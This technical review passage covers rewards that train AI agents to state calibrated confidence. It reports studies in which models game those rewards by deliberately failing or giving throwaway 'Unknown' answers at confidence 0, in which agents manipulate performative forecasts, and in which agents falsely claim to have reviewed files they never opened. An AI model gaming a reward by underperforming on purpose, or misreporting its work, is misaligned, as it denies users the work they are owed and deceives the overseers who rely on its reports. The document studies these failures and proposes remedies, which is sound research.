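Training changes a model in small steps, so the slope of the average reward matters as well as its sign. At k = 2, the average reward falls until p reaches 0.25 and rises after that. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time therefore gets more reward by doing slightly worse, while one that succeeds 40% of the time gets more by doing slightly better. The second agent would get even more by failing every time, but it may improve past 50% without ever discovering that.

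At k = 1, attempting a hard task earns only slightly more reward than submitting an empty patch. An attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average, so if the developer also penalises long runs by more than that, the empty patch again earns more. A weight of 0.5 gives the attempt a larger advantage.

Damani and colleagues prove a general version of the bound. Let the reward for success be λ and let S(q, y) be the calibration penalty. Honest effort always pays at least as well as doing worse on purpose if

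S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

A small rise in p turns a few failures into successes. Each of these gains λ but changes the penalty from S(p, 0) to S(p, 1). (The agent also adjusts its stated confidence, but a tiny change around the best value barely affects its expected reward.) For the weighted Brier penalty, the penalty changes by k(1 − 2p), which is largest at p = 0, where it is k. An agent that states 0 and succeeds must earn at least as much as one that states 0 and fails, so with λ = 1, k can be at most 1.

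The logarithmic penalty breaks this rule at every weight, because the penalty for succeeding grows without limit as the agent's stated confidence approaches zero. At a weight of 1, the agent gets a higher expected reward from failing on purpose than from trying if its chance of success is below about 65%. A weight of 0.25 reduces this threshold to about 5%, and a weight of 0.1 reduces it to roughly one in 8,000, but no positive weight reduces it to zero. A developer has to stop the agent from stating very low confidences to remove the problem completely.

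Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game to test whether a model would find the loophole. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier reward predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic reward gave the invalid answer almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

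### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, let the bonus for a correct answer vary with the stated confidence. They write f(q) for the total reward when the answer is correct and g(q) for the reward when it is wrong. A safe reward has to meet three conditions:

- f rises with confidence and g falls.
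- For any true probability p, stating q = p gives the highest average reward.
- The average reward for honest effort, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p.

The last condition has to hold over the whole range of success probabilities, because an agent can always lower its own chance of success. An agent with a 40% chance can submit junk half the time and honestly state 20%. If its expected reward is higher at 20% than at 40%, it has a reason to do this.

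Tan and colleagues turn these conditions into a short test. There must be a function h(q), negative everywhere between 0 and 1, such that

h(q) = f′(q) / (q − 1) = g′(q) / q

and f must be at least as large as g as q approaches 0. The equation means that, at the honest value, a slight increase in stated confidence gains as much from the successes as it loses from the failures. It is enough to compare f and g near 0 because f rises and g falls from there. For the weighted Brier reward, h is −2k, f starts at 1 − k and g starts at 0, which gives the same limit of k = 1. Rewarding correctness alone passes a weaker version of the test in which h can be zero. It never makes failure profitable, but it doesn't reward honest confidence either.

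These conditions don't discourage an agent from checking its work to make the outcome more predictable. At k = 1, an agent whose patch has a 50% chance of passing earns 0.25 on average. If it runs a test that reveals whether the patch works, it can state 1 or 0 and earn 0.5 on average, even if it doesn't fix the patch.

A developer may want an agent to give up on hopeless tasks, for example because wrong answers do harm. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold a and subtracting f(a) from the reward for a correct answer and g(a) from the reward for a wrong one. With RLCR's reward, an agent that tries and honestly reports its chance of success, p, then earns (p − a)² on average, which increases with p only when p is above a. But an agent that fails on purpose and predicts it earns a², so trying earns more only when p exceeds 2a. If the developer wants giving up to earn more only when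 p is below 25%, a has to be 12.5%.

### Where gaming appeared

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with each reward on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, easy questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. The table shows accuracy after training.

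| Reward | When failing pays | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, k = 1 | Never | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, k = 2 | p below 0.5 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | p below 0.65 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
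| Logarithmic, weight 0.19, confidence limited | Never | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty only | p below 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier weight reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on easy questions, 44% on medium ones and 53% on hard ones. This pattern matches the formula, under which failing increases the reward only when success is unlikely. The logarithmic reward, which has a higher threshold, caused larger losses. In the limited version, the lowest confidence the model could state was about 0.005, and at that value a correct answer still received a slightly higher reward than a wrong one.

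The formula does not predict where gaming will occur. On BigMath, doubling the Brier weight changed almost nothing, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On DeepMath, the same reward drove accuracy to zero, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise solve about half the time. This may be because the model's success rate on most DeepMath problems was below the 50% threshold early in training, so it learned to fail on all of them, while the many easy problems in BigMath led it to keep trying. As with BigMath, Damani and colleagues saw no gaming when they used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA.

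When the model gamed the reward, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This response is accurate and might look honest to a user, but the model has stopped attempting questions it could sometimes answer. "Deliberate" describes the incentive here, since training can reinforce such answers without the model planning to fail.

Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training even while the model gives up on a subset of questions. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model rewarded only for correctness. The experiments used models with only a few billion parameters and questions with short answers, so it is unclear how readily a large coding agent would learn the same strategy.

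### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Some rewards that meet the conditions still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. An agent that is unsure of its chance of success will do better under these rewards if it errs toward underconfidence, although the difference in penalties doesn't affect an agent that knows its exact chance.

Tan and colleagues order the rewards from overconfident to underconfident. Correctness alone is at the overconfident end, RLCR's reward is in the middle, and a hybrid is at the underconfident end. The hybrid gives q for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The rewards between the two ends have an adjustable strength, set to 4 in the table below. The table shows how much average reward an agent with a 70% chance of success loses by misstating its confidence.

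| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence, strength 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence, strength 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The trained models mostly followed this order. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence decreased towards the other end of the range. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were badly formatted. On BigMath, RLCR's reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models.

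The hybrid can reduce accuracy, though it looks attractive for coding agents, which tend to be overconfident. On DeepMath, the Qwen2.5 model solved 33% of easy problems and 29% of hard ones after training with the hybrid, compared with 53% and 42% after training on correctness alone. An agent can't increase its reward under the hybrid by failing deliberately, so the lower accuracy must have another cause. The hybrid may give too little reward for attempting hard problems. An attempt with a 30% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under training on correctness alone.

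### When a forecast changes the result

Researchers call a prediction performative when making it affects the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run leads readers to withdraw their money.

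A coding agent's forecast can affect whether the task succeeds by changing the agent's own effort. If the agent writes early in a run that the task will probably fail, it may read that note later and stop testing. The forecast can also affect the result by changing what other people do, such as when a manager gives promising runs more computing time.

Suppose that extra time raises the chance of success with the stated confidence q:

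chance of success = 0.2 + 0.6q

The only forecast that turns out to be accurate is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier loss for a forecast q is 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5.

| Stated confidence | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

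The honest forecast gets the worst score available. An extreme forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the Brier score by more than the error worsens it.

Adding RLCR's reward for correct work breaks the tie between confidences of 0 and 1. The average reward becomes 0.4q + 0.2q², which is 0 at a confidence of 0, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.6 at 1. The agent therefore does best by claiming certainty and getting the extra time.

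If a reviewer repairs work that the agent doubts, the agent has an incentive to understate its confidence instead. Suppose the chance of success after review is 0.8 − 0.6q. The honest forecast is again 0.5, and it now gives the lowest expected Brier loss. But when the agent is also rewarded for correct work, it does best by stating about 0.36, because the extra help raises its success rate from 50% to 58%.

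*Performative Prediction* (2020) names the two kinds of solution. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the outcomes it produces, as 0.5 is in the table. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction scores better once each prediction's effects are counted, as with 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, there are cases where the only accurate forecast is not the best-scoring one. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is exactly 0 or 1.

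The error is small if the forecast has little influence on the outcome. For a forecast of success or failure under the Brier score, the error is at most half the slope of the line that relates confidence to the chance of success. If raising confidence from 0 to 1 changes the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 5 points. RLCR's extra reward for success doubles that limit to 10 points. Some scoring rules can make the error as small as the developer likes, but they make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, such as failed, partly finished and complete, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

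A developer can also hold the observed success rate fixed while adjusting the forecast, then repeat with new data. In the example, the forecast starts at 0.9, moves to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and eventually settles at 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that such methods can converge on the prediction with the worst score, as this one does. That is fine for a manager who wants accurate forecasts, but only 50% of runs then succeed, compared with 80% when every run gets the most time. If the time is available, the manager should give it to every run and ignore the forecast.

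An agent's forecasts can be accurate even when they influence the outcome. In one version of the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. Forecasts of 10% and 90% get equally good Brier scores on average, and both do better than 60%, even though the bank usually survives after a forecast of 10% and usually fails after one of 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from accurate ones. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the usual model of forecasting and constructs a class of scoring rules that discourage such manipulation.

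### Remedies and their costs

Each of the following remedies leaves some way for the agent to influence its own score.

| Remedy | Stops deliberate failure | Stops effects through the agent's effort | Stops effects through a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confidence after the work is frozen, and test that version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a separate model make the assessment | Yes | Only if the agent can't see it | No |
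| Let the prediction reward update only the statement | Largely | Only if the statement comes last | No |
| Withhold some forecasts at random and score only those | No | No | Yes |

The simplest remedy is to freeze the work. The agent submits its patch, states its confidence, and can't change anything afterwards. The developer has to test the patch as submitted, before a reviewer repairs it. The agent can still submit an empty patch, so the limit on k remains necessary. The main drawback is the loss of early warnings, since a manager can't use a final estimate to stop a run halfway. Hathidara's agent stated its confidence at every step, so a forecast could affect its later effort, but it completed tasks no less often after training.

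A separate assessor removes the agent's incentive to fail on purpose, because the agent receives no reward for the prediction. The assessor needs its own parameters, or training it would also change the agent. Damani and colleagues tested a linear probe on the internal activations of the model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, the probe's ECE was 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, compared with 0.66 for a full-sized classifier. On other datasets, its ECE rose to 0.38. Small classifiers did better when given an RLCR model's written analysis of its uncertainty, while the largest classifier gained little from it. A developer who wants a small assessor may therefore still need to train the agent to explain its uncertainty.

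Preventing the prediction reward from directly updating the work can avoid a complete collapse. Damani and colleagues started with a model that had ordinary training on HotpotQA, then trained it further with only the Brier penalty. When they updated the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Updating only the analysis and the confidence avoided this, but the model's confidence still distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect answers. The protection isn't complete, because the same parameters produce both the work and the stated confidence. It also fails if the agent states its confidence early and reads it later. Training could then favour an early "0.1" because the agent gives up after writing it, even though the reward never directly updates the decision to give up.

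The idea of withholding forecasts comes from work by Armstrong and O'Rorke on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the general approach as having the oracle predict a world it cannot influence. The developer hides the forecast from everyone in a random share of runs, handles those runs in a standard way and scores the forecasts afterwards. Forecasts from the other runs are shown but earn no reward. Since the agent can't tell which forecasts will be scored, it does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

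If 35% of runs succeed with the standard amount of computing time, the agent in the earlier example should state 0.35. When the manager adjusts the time in response, the chance of success becomes 41%, so the forecast is six points too low for the runs that people act on. This matters less when the manager wants to know which patches need review, because the useful number is then the chance of success without special attention.

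The larger drawback of withholding forecasts is the loss of data and help. If the developer withholds one forecast in ten and scores only those, it needs ten times as many runs to score the same number, and the withheld runs get no targeted review even when the agent expects them to fail. This is mostly a problem when an agent learns from real use, since no manager needs to see the forecasts during ordinary training. The developer can hide a forecast from the agent that made it only by deleting it from the record the agent reads as it works.

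Withholding also affects the safe weight. A developer might multiply the prediction reward by ten to make up for scoring only one run in ten. The average weight is still 1, so the agent still earns more reward by trying, as long as it can't tell which runs are scored. If it can, the weight in those runs is 10, and the agent earns more by deliberately failing any task where its chance of success is below 90%.

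## Training agents to predict the outcome of long tasks

In most experiments so far, a model gave one short answer and stated one confidence. A coding agent may run fifty commands before hidden tests show whether its work succeeded, and a manager may want an estimate of its chances well before then. If the agent states a confidence after each command, the developer training it has only one pass or fail result with which to score all fifty confidences and work out which commands helped.

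### One outcome, many steps

Hathidara's method treats each confidence the agent states as its estimate of how likely the whole attempt is to succeed, given what has happened so far. It therefore labels every step with the attempt's final outcome rather than with whether that step was correct, since several actions may be reasonable at any point.

The outcome of a single attempt can be a misleading label. Suppose an agent predicts a 0.8 chance of success at step 5, stays on course until step 20, and then makes a fatal mistake. Its prediction counts as an error. But if 80% of the attempts that reach the same situation as at step 5 succeed, predicting 0.8 still earns the highest average reward.

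The reward for one step in the basic version is

r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

Here c is the stated confidence, Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e is 1 if the agent writes its confidence in the required format. The middle term is a bonus for staying away from 0 and 1. The training algorithm then computes how strongly to reinforce the step:

A = (Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

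The averages cover all six attempts at the same task. Suppose one of the six attempts succeeds and the squared-error part averages 0.70. Without the bonus and the format term, three steps would score as follows.

| Step | From the outcome | From the confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, confidence 0.7 | +0.83 | +0.21 | +1.04 |
| Failed attempt, confidence 0.7 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.36 |
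| Failed attempt, confidence 0.1 | −0.17 | +0.29 | +0.12 |

The outcome part of the reward is the same for every step of an attempt, so a good action in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the action that caused the failure. As with RLCR, the total reward applies to the whole response, so rewarding the accurate doubt in the last row also makes the failed attempt's action more likely.

### Results on household tasks

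In the main experiment, the agent learned online, from its own attempts during training. In each of 120 training rounds, it attempted four ALFWorld tasks six times each, with up to 30 steps per attempt. Hathidara then tested the agent on 128 other tasks.

Four versions of the reward scored confidence. "Balanced" versions give successes and failures equal total weight within a group. "Dispersion" versions replace the bonus for avoiding 0 and 1 with a bonus for differing from the group's average confidence. A control agent earned rewards for completing tasks and using the right format, but not for accurate confidence. The last two columns cover only the first three steps.

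| Training | Attempts that succeed | Average confidence | ECE | Pooled AUROC, early | Within-task AUROC, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Brier | 19.4% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Balanced Brier | 19.7% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Balanced with dispersion | 20.3% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

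Calibration error fell sharply, and early pooled AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10. All four AUROC gains are statistically significant, but the control's small gain is not.

The agent completed about as many tasks as before. This is only weakly reassuring, because the control agent, which was also rewarded for completing tasks, didn't improve at them either. The experiment therefore can't show whether a confidence reward would slow learning in an agent that was otherwise improving.

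Much of the fall in ECE comes from the agents learning the base rate. Failed attempts run much longer than successful ones, so although a fifth of attempts succeed, only about 5% of steps belong to a successful attempt. An agent that always stated this rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version. The four trained agents' Brier scores over all steps are in the same range. In the first three steps, the agents do roughly 3–12% better than a constant prediction.

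The bonus for avoiding 0 and 1 also causes some of the remaining error. With it, an agent whose true chance of success is p gets the most reward by stating a confidence of about 0.14 + 0.71p, so an agent with no chance of success should state 0.14. This fits the average confidence of 0.16 in the two versions that use the bonus. In separate tests on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the bonus lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68. A developer who wants accurate probabilities should probably leave the bonus out.

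### Hard tasks and bad attempts

The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and to do so sooner. Before training, the AUROC of its confidence at the first step was 0.56, and in a separate check that removed the randomness from its output, it stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 on every task. After training, the first-step AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent states this confidence before it sees the result of any action, so it can only be judging the task and its own first move.

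It did not detectably improve at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara chose within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test before running the experiment, and no version passed. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The formula explains why learning about tasks is easier. When all six attempts fail, the outcome part is zero for every step, but the confidence part still favours the steps where the agent stated the lowest numbers. The agent therefore learns to doubt that kind of task from the first step. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the same opening situation is labelled both a success and a failure, and the agent must find a difference between the attempts to do better than stating their average.

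Results in other settings are mixed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the share of successful attempts rose from 15% to 26%, and within-task AUROC over the first three steps improved by 0.07 in a comparison on shared tasks. But the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.51, below the control's 0.52, so Hathidara does not credit the gain to the confidence reward. On WebShop, under 2% of attempts succeeded, too few to judge. A 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld gained 0.03 in pooled AUROC, which may be noise.

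Hathidara also tried offline training, in which the agent learns from recorded attempts without carrying out the actions it chooses. The program cuts each recording off at some step, and the agent writes eight possible next steps, each with a confidence. The agent earns reward for matching the recorded action, using the right format and predicting the recorded outcome. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop.

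These figures look stronger than the online ones but are harder to interpret, because each game had only one recording, so attempts at the same task couldn't be compared. A formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After a statistical correction for both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training. The choice of scoring rule made little difference to the ranking. Six rules, including one that isn't proper, scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop.

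### Giving credit to single actions

An agent that could accurately predict its chance of success at every step would also help with credit assignment, which means working out which actions helped and which hurt. For example, if the predicted chance rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after the agent finds the right function, then falls to 0.3 after an edit, we can infer that finding the function helped and the edit hurt.

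Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, trained agents this way on five benchmarks. A critic, which is a separate predictor used only during training, estimates the chance of success p at each step, and an action's immediate credit is

δₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

The method replaces the last prediction with the actual outcome, and also gives each action a share of the later changes in the predictions. It adds this credit to the usual signal, but gives it less weight when the critic's Brier score is little better than the score from always predicting the base rate. Success rates were up to 4.1 percentage points higher than with the compared methods.

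Liu and colleagues also tested how well an ordinary critic, which predicts future reward, can compare actions. They tried several next actions from the same point in a task and ran each one to the end several times. The critic ranked the actions hardly better than chance when the end of the task was far off. Hathidara's agent had similar trouble telling attempts at the same task apart.

Replacing the critic with the agent's own stated confidence would be risky. The changes in confidence over an attempt add up to the outcome minus the first prediction, so an agent could collect extra credit by stating low confidence at first and raising it later.

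### Search tools and code tools

Tools can change an agent's confidence even without a reward for accuracy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After training to use the tool |
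|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program can crash and reveal a mistake, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the agent takes as support for its answer. Even when the model ran code, its average confidence in its wrong answers was still at least 0.87.

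They then trained three small search agents to state a confidence with the final answer. This is a simpler problem than Hathidara's, because the agent makes only one prediction, after it has finished. One reward was RLCR's. Another, which they call MSCR, pays

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer
- −β₂q² for a wrong one

where q is the stated confidence. Any correct answer therefore earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the familiar Brier reward with a larger bonus for being correct, and the relative weight of the Brier term is β/(1 + β), always below the limit of 1 at which deliberate failure starts to pay. If they differ, the reward is no longer proper.

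The table compares ordinary training with both rewards on Natural Questions, which was in the training data, and on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, which was not.

| Model | Reward | Natural Questions accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| | RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |
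| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 61.1% | 0.36 | 40.7% | 0.44 |
| | RLCR | 65.2% | 0.22 | 24.4% | 0.05 |
| | MSCR | 69.3% | 0.24 | 40.9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 45.7% | 0.45 | 42.2% | 0.29 |
| | RLCR | 28.5% | 0.12 | 33.1% | 0.04 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.27 | 41.8% | 0.11 |

RLCR gave the best calibration but reduced the smallest model's correct answers on Natural Questions by about half. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.98, which is suspiciously high and would be expected if the model gave a throwaway answer with a confidence of 0 whenever it was unsure. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. RLCR rewards trying a hard question only slightly more than giving a throwaway answer, which may not be enough to keep a model working through several searches.

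MSCR kept accuracy at or above the ordinary level, except for tiny losses with Qwen3-4B, and raised AUROC for all three models. Confidence was still off by 24 to 30 points on Natural Questions. With a code interpreter, MSCR lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to between 0.52 and 0.57 on the harder AIME problems.

### Working on after the patch is right

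Coding agents also make the opposite error, continuing to work on patches that would already pass. Yang and colleagues studied what Qwen3.6-27B did after its own tests first passed. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, it ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of the runs, it then submitted the patch it already had when the tests passed.

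When the agent's tests first passed, the researchers added a short question about whether it would submit now. It answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, and usually continued checking without answering. Yet in 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the bug report, the patch and the passing test, was also too cautious, judging that 160 of 272 correct patches needed more work.

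*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a similar problem during reinforcement learning. Some agents checked their work repeatedly and never submitted it, which the paper attributes mainly to underconfidence. The developers responded by forcing a submission when a run reached its limit.

Continuing isn't always a sign of poor judgement, because a passing self-test is wrong about 30% of the time. What matters for stopping is whether more work would help:

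continue if value of a solved task × (chance of success at the end − chance of success now) > cost of the remaining work

An agent should also stop when its patch is wrong but further work won't fix it. In mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a failing patch at that point, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one. Even an agent with perfectly calibrated confidence in its current patch would therefore still need to estimate what further work would achieve.

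A simple rule did fairly well without any such estimate. It ends the run once the same patch has passed the agent's own tests twice. On 386 new runs, it cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point.

Yang and colleagues then trained the agent to follow this rule by itself. They cut off 215 of its recorded runs at the point where the rule would stop them and added a submission as the correct next message. Another 896 examples ended earlier and used the agent's actual next message instead. The agent learned to imitate these messages without reinforcement learning or hidden tests.

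Over six training runs and 256 unseen tasks, the agent cost 30% less and solved 1.2 points fewer tasks on average, with results from −3.1 to +1.2 points. The saving is solid, but the effect on quality is uncertain, because the researchers wanted to rule out a loss of more than 2 points and couldn't. The position of the stop examples was essential. When the researchers placed them at random earlier commands, the agent gave up on almost every task and solved 2.2% of them.

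In SWE-agent, a program with its own editing tools and a review step, more of the late work was useful. The trained agent saved 57%, but its solve rate fell by 3.2 points. Using hidden tests to label the training examples didn't help. When the examples stopped at the first self-test where the hidden tests also passed, the agent saved 51% and its solve rate fell by 4.5 points. A correct patch and a subtly wrong one can look the same to the agent, so it can't copy a decision that depends on the difference. A reward for stated confidence would at least let it report an intermediate confidence, such as 0.7, in both cases.

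### What exists for real software projects

No published training run appears to reward a coding agent for accurately predicting whether its own patch to a real software project will pass hidden tests, though a laboratory may have done this without publishing it. Existing experiments separately include most of the components of such a run.

The closest work, *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), trains a monitor to watch another agent. It used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded runs of 4,867 software tasks, and labelled earlier moments of each run with the run's final test result, much as Hathidara did. The monitor reads the three most recent steps at regular intervals and estimates whether the run will fail. When it watched GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, training raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.62 among moments at which the runs had cost similar amounts.

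That is a weak signal, and its value depended on the tasks. On Verified, the monitor stopped 5% of the failing runs and 1% of the successful ones, and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. With the same stopping threshold on SWE-bench Pro, it lowered that cost by 24% but ended 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. Claude Opus 5, with no special training for this, reached 0.75 when it read another Claude model's runs on Verified, compared with 0.56 for the monitor. But it was expensive enough to raise the cost per solved task by a third.

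Other projects train a separate model to judge finished patches. *Dockerless* (2026) uses hidden-test results to train a model that explores the code and gives a verdict. The model in *SWE-World* (2026) also predicts test results, but it is given the tests, so its task is quite different from an agent's.

A few projects reward one model for both doing a task and checking the work. *V₁* (2026) rewards a model for writing programs and for judging them, but the problems are self-contained exercises. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent works in real projects and writes a test along with each patch. Its reward depends on whether the patch is correct and whether the test catches faulty variants, but it does not have to estimate the probability that the patch is correct.

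A developer who already trains a coding agent with hidden tests could add the missing reward for accurate predictions with little extra work. Evaluating the result would take more effort. To find out whether the agent can recognise its own bad patches or only hard bugs, a study would need many tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

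## Reporting partly finished work accurately

A single confidence estimate covers only whether a whole task will pass. Many jobs end partly finished, and whoever assigned the job needs to know which parts are missing. Currently, agents often claim to have finished parts they skipped, or they leave those parts out of the report.

### File reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs, to measure how often this happens. Two jobs involve documents: turning a software team's backlog into a plan and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files for each job fit within every model's context window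 (the amount of text it can process at once), so a lack of space can't explain why an agent skipped a file.

Eight commercial models worked in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except for the three code jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review, so an agent that didn't mention a gap left out something it had been asked to report.

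A program then searched the record of each run for lines of text that occur in only one file, and counted a file as opened if the agent's tools had returned at least one such line from it. This standard is lenient, since in 18% of the runs counted as opening every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. When an agent left a file unopened, a language model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files. The last three columns of the table are shares of these incomplete runs.

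| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
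| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but its reports were misleading for about three quarters of its incomplete reviews. A test that counted only false statements would still rank it as by far the most honest model.

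Each job also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The difference came from unread text, since agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 2% of the others. The false claims hid this from users. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Ranking the reports only by the number of defects found would put the agents that admitted a gap last.

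Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, either requiring or forbidding them to hand parts of the review to subagents (other agents that the main agent directs). Requiring subagents raised the share of complete reviews, but it didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. Depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, and this share rose for the Claude models.

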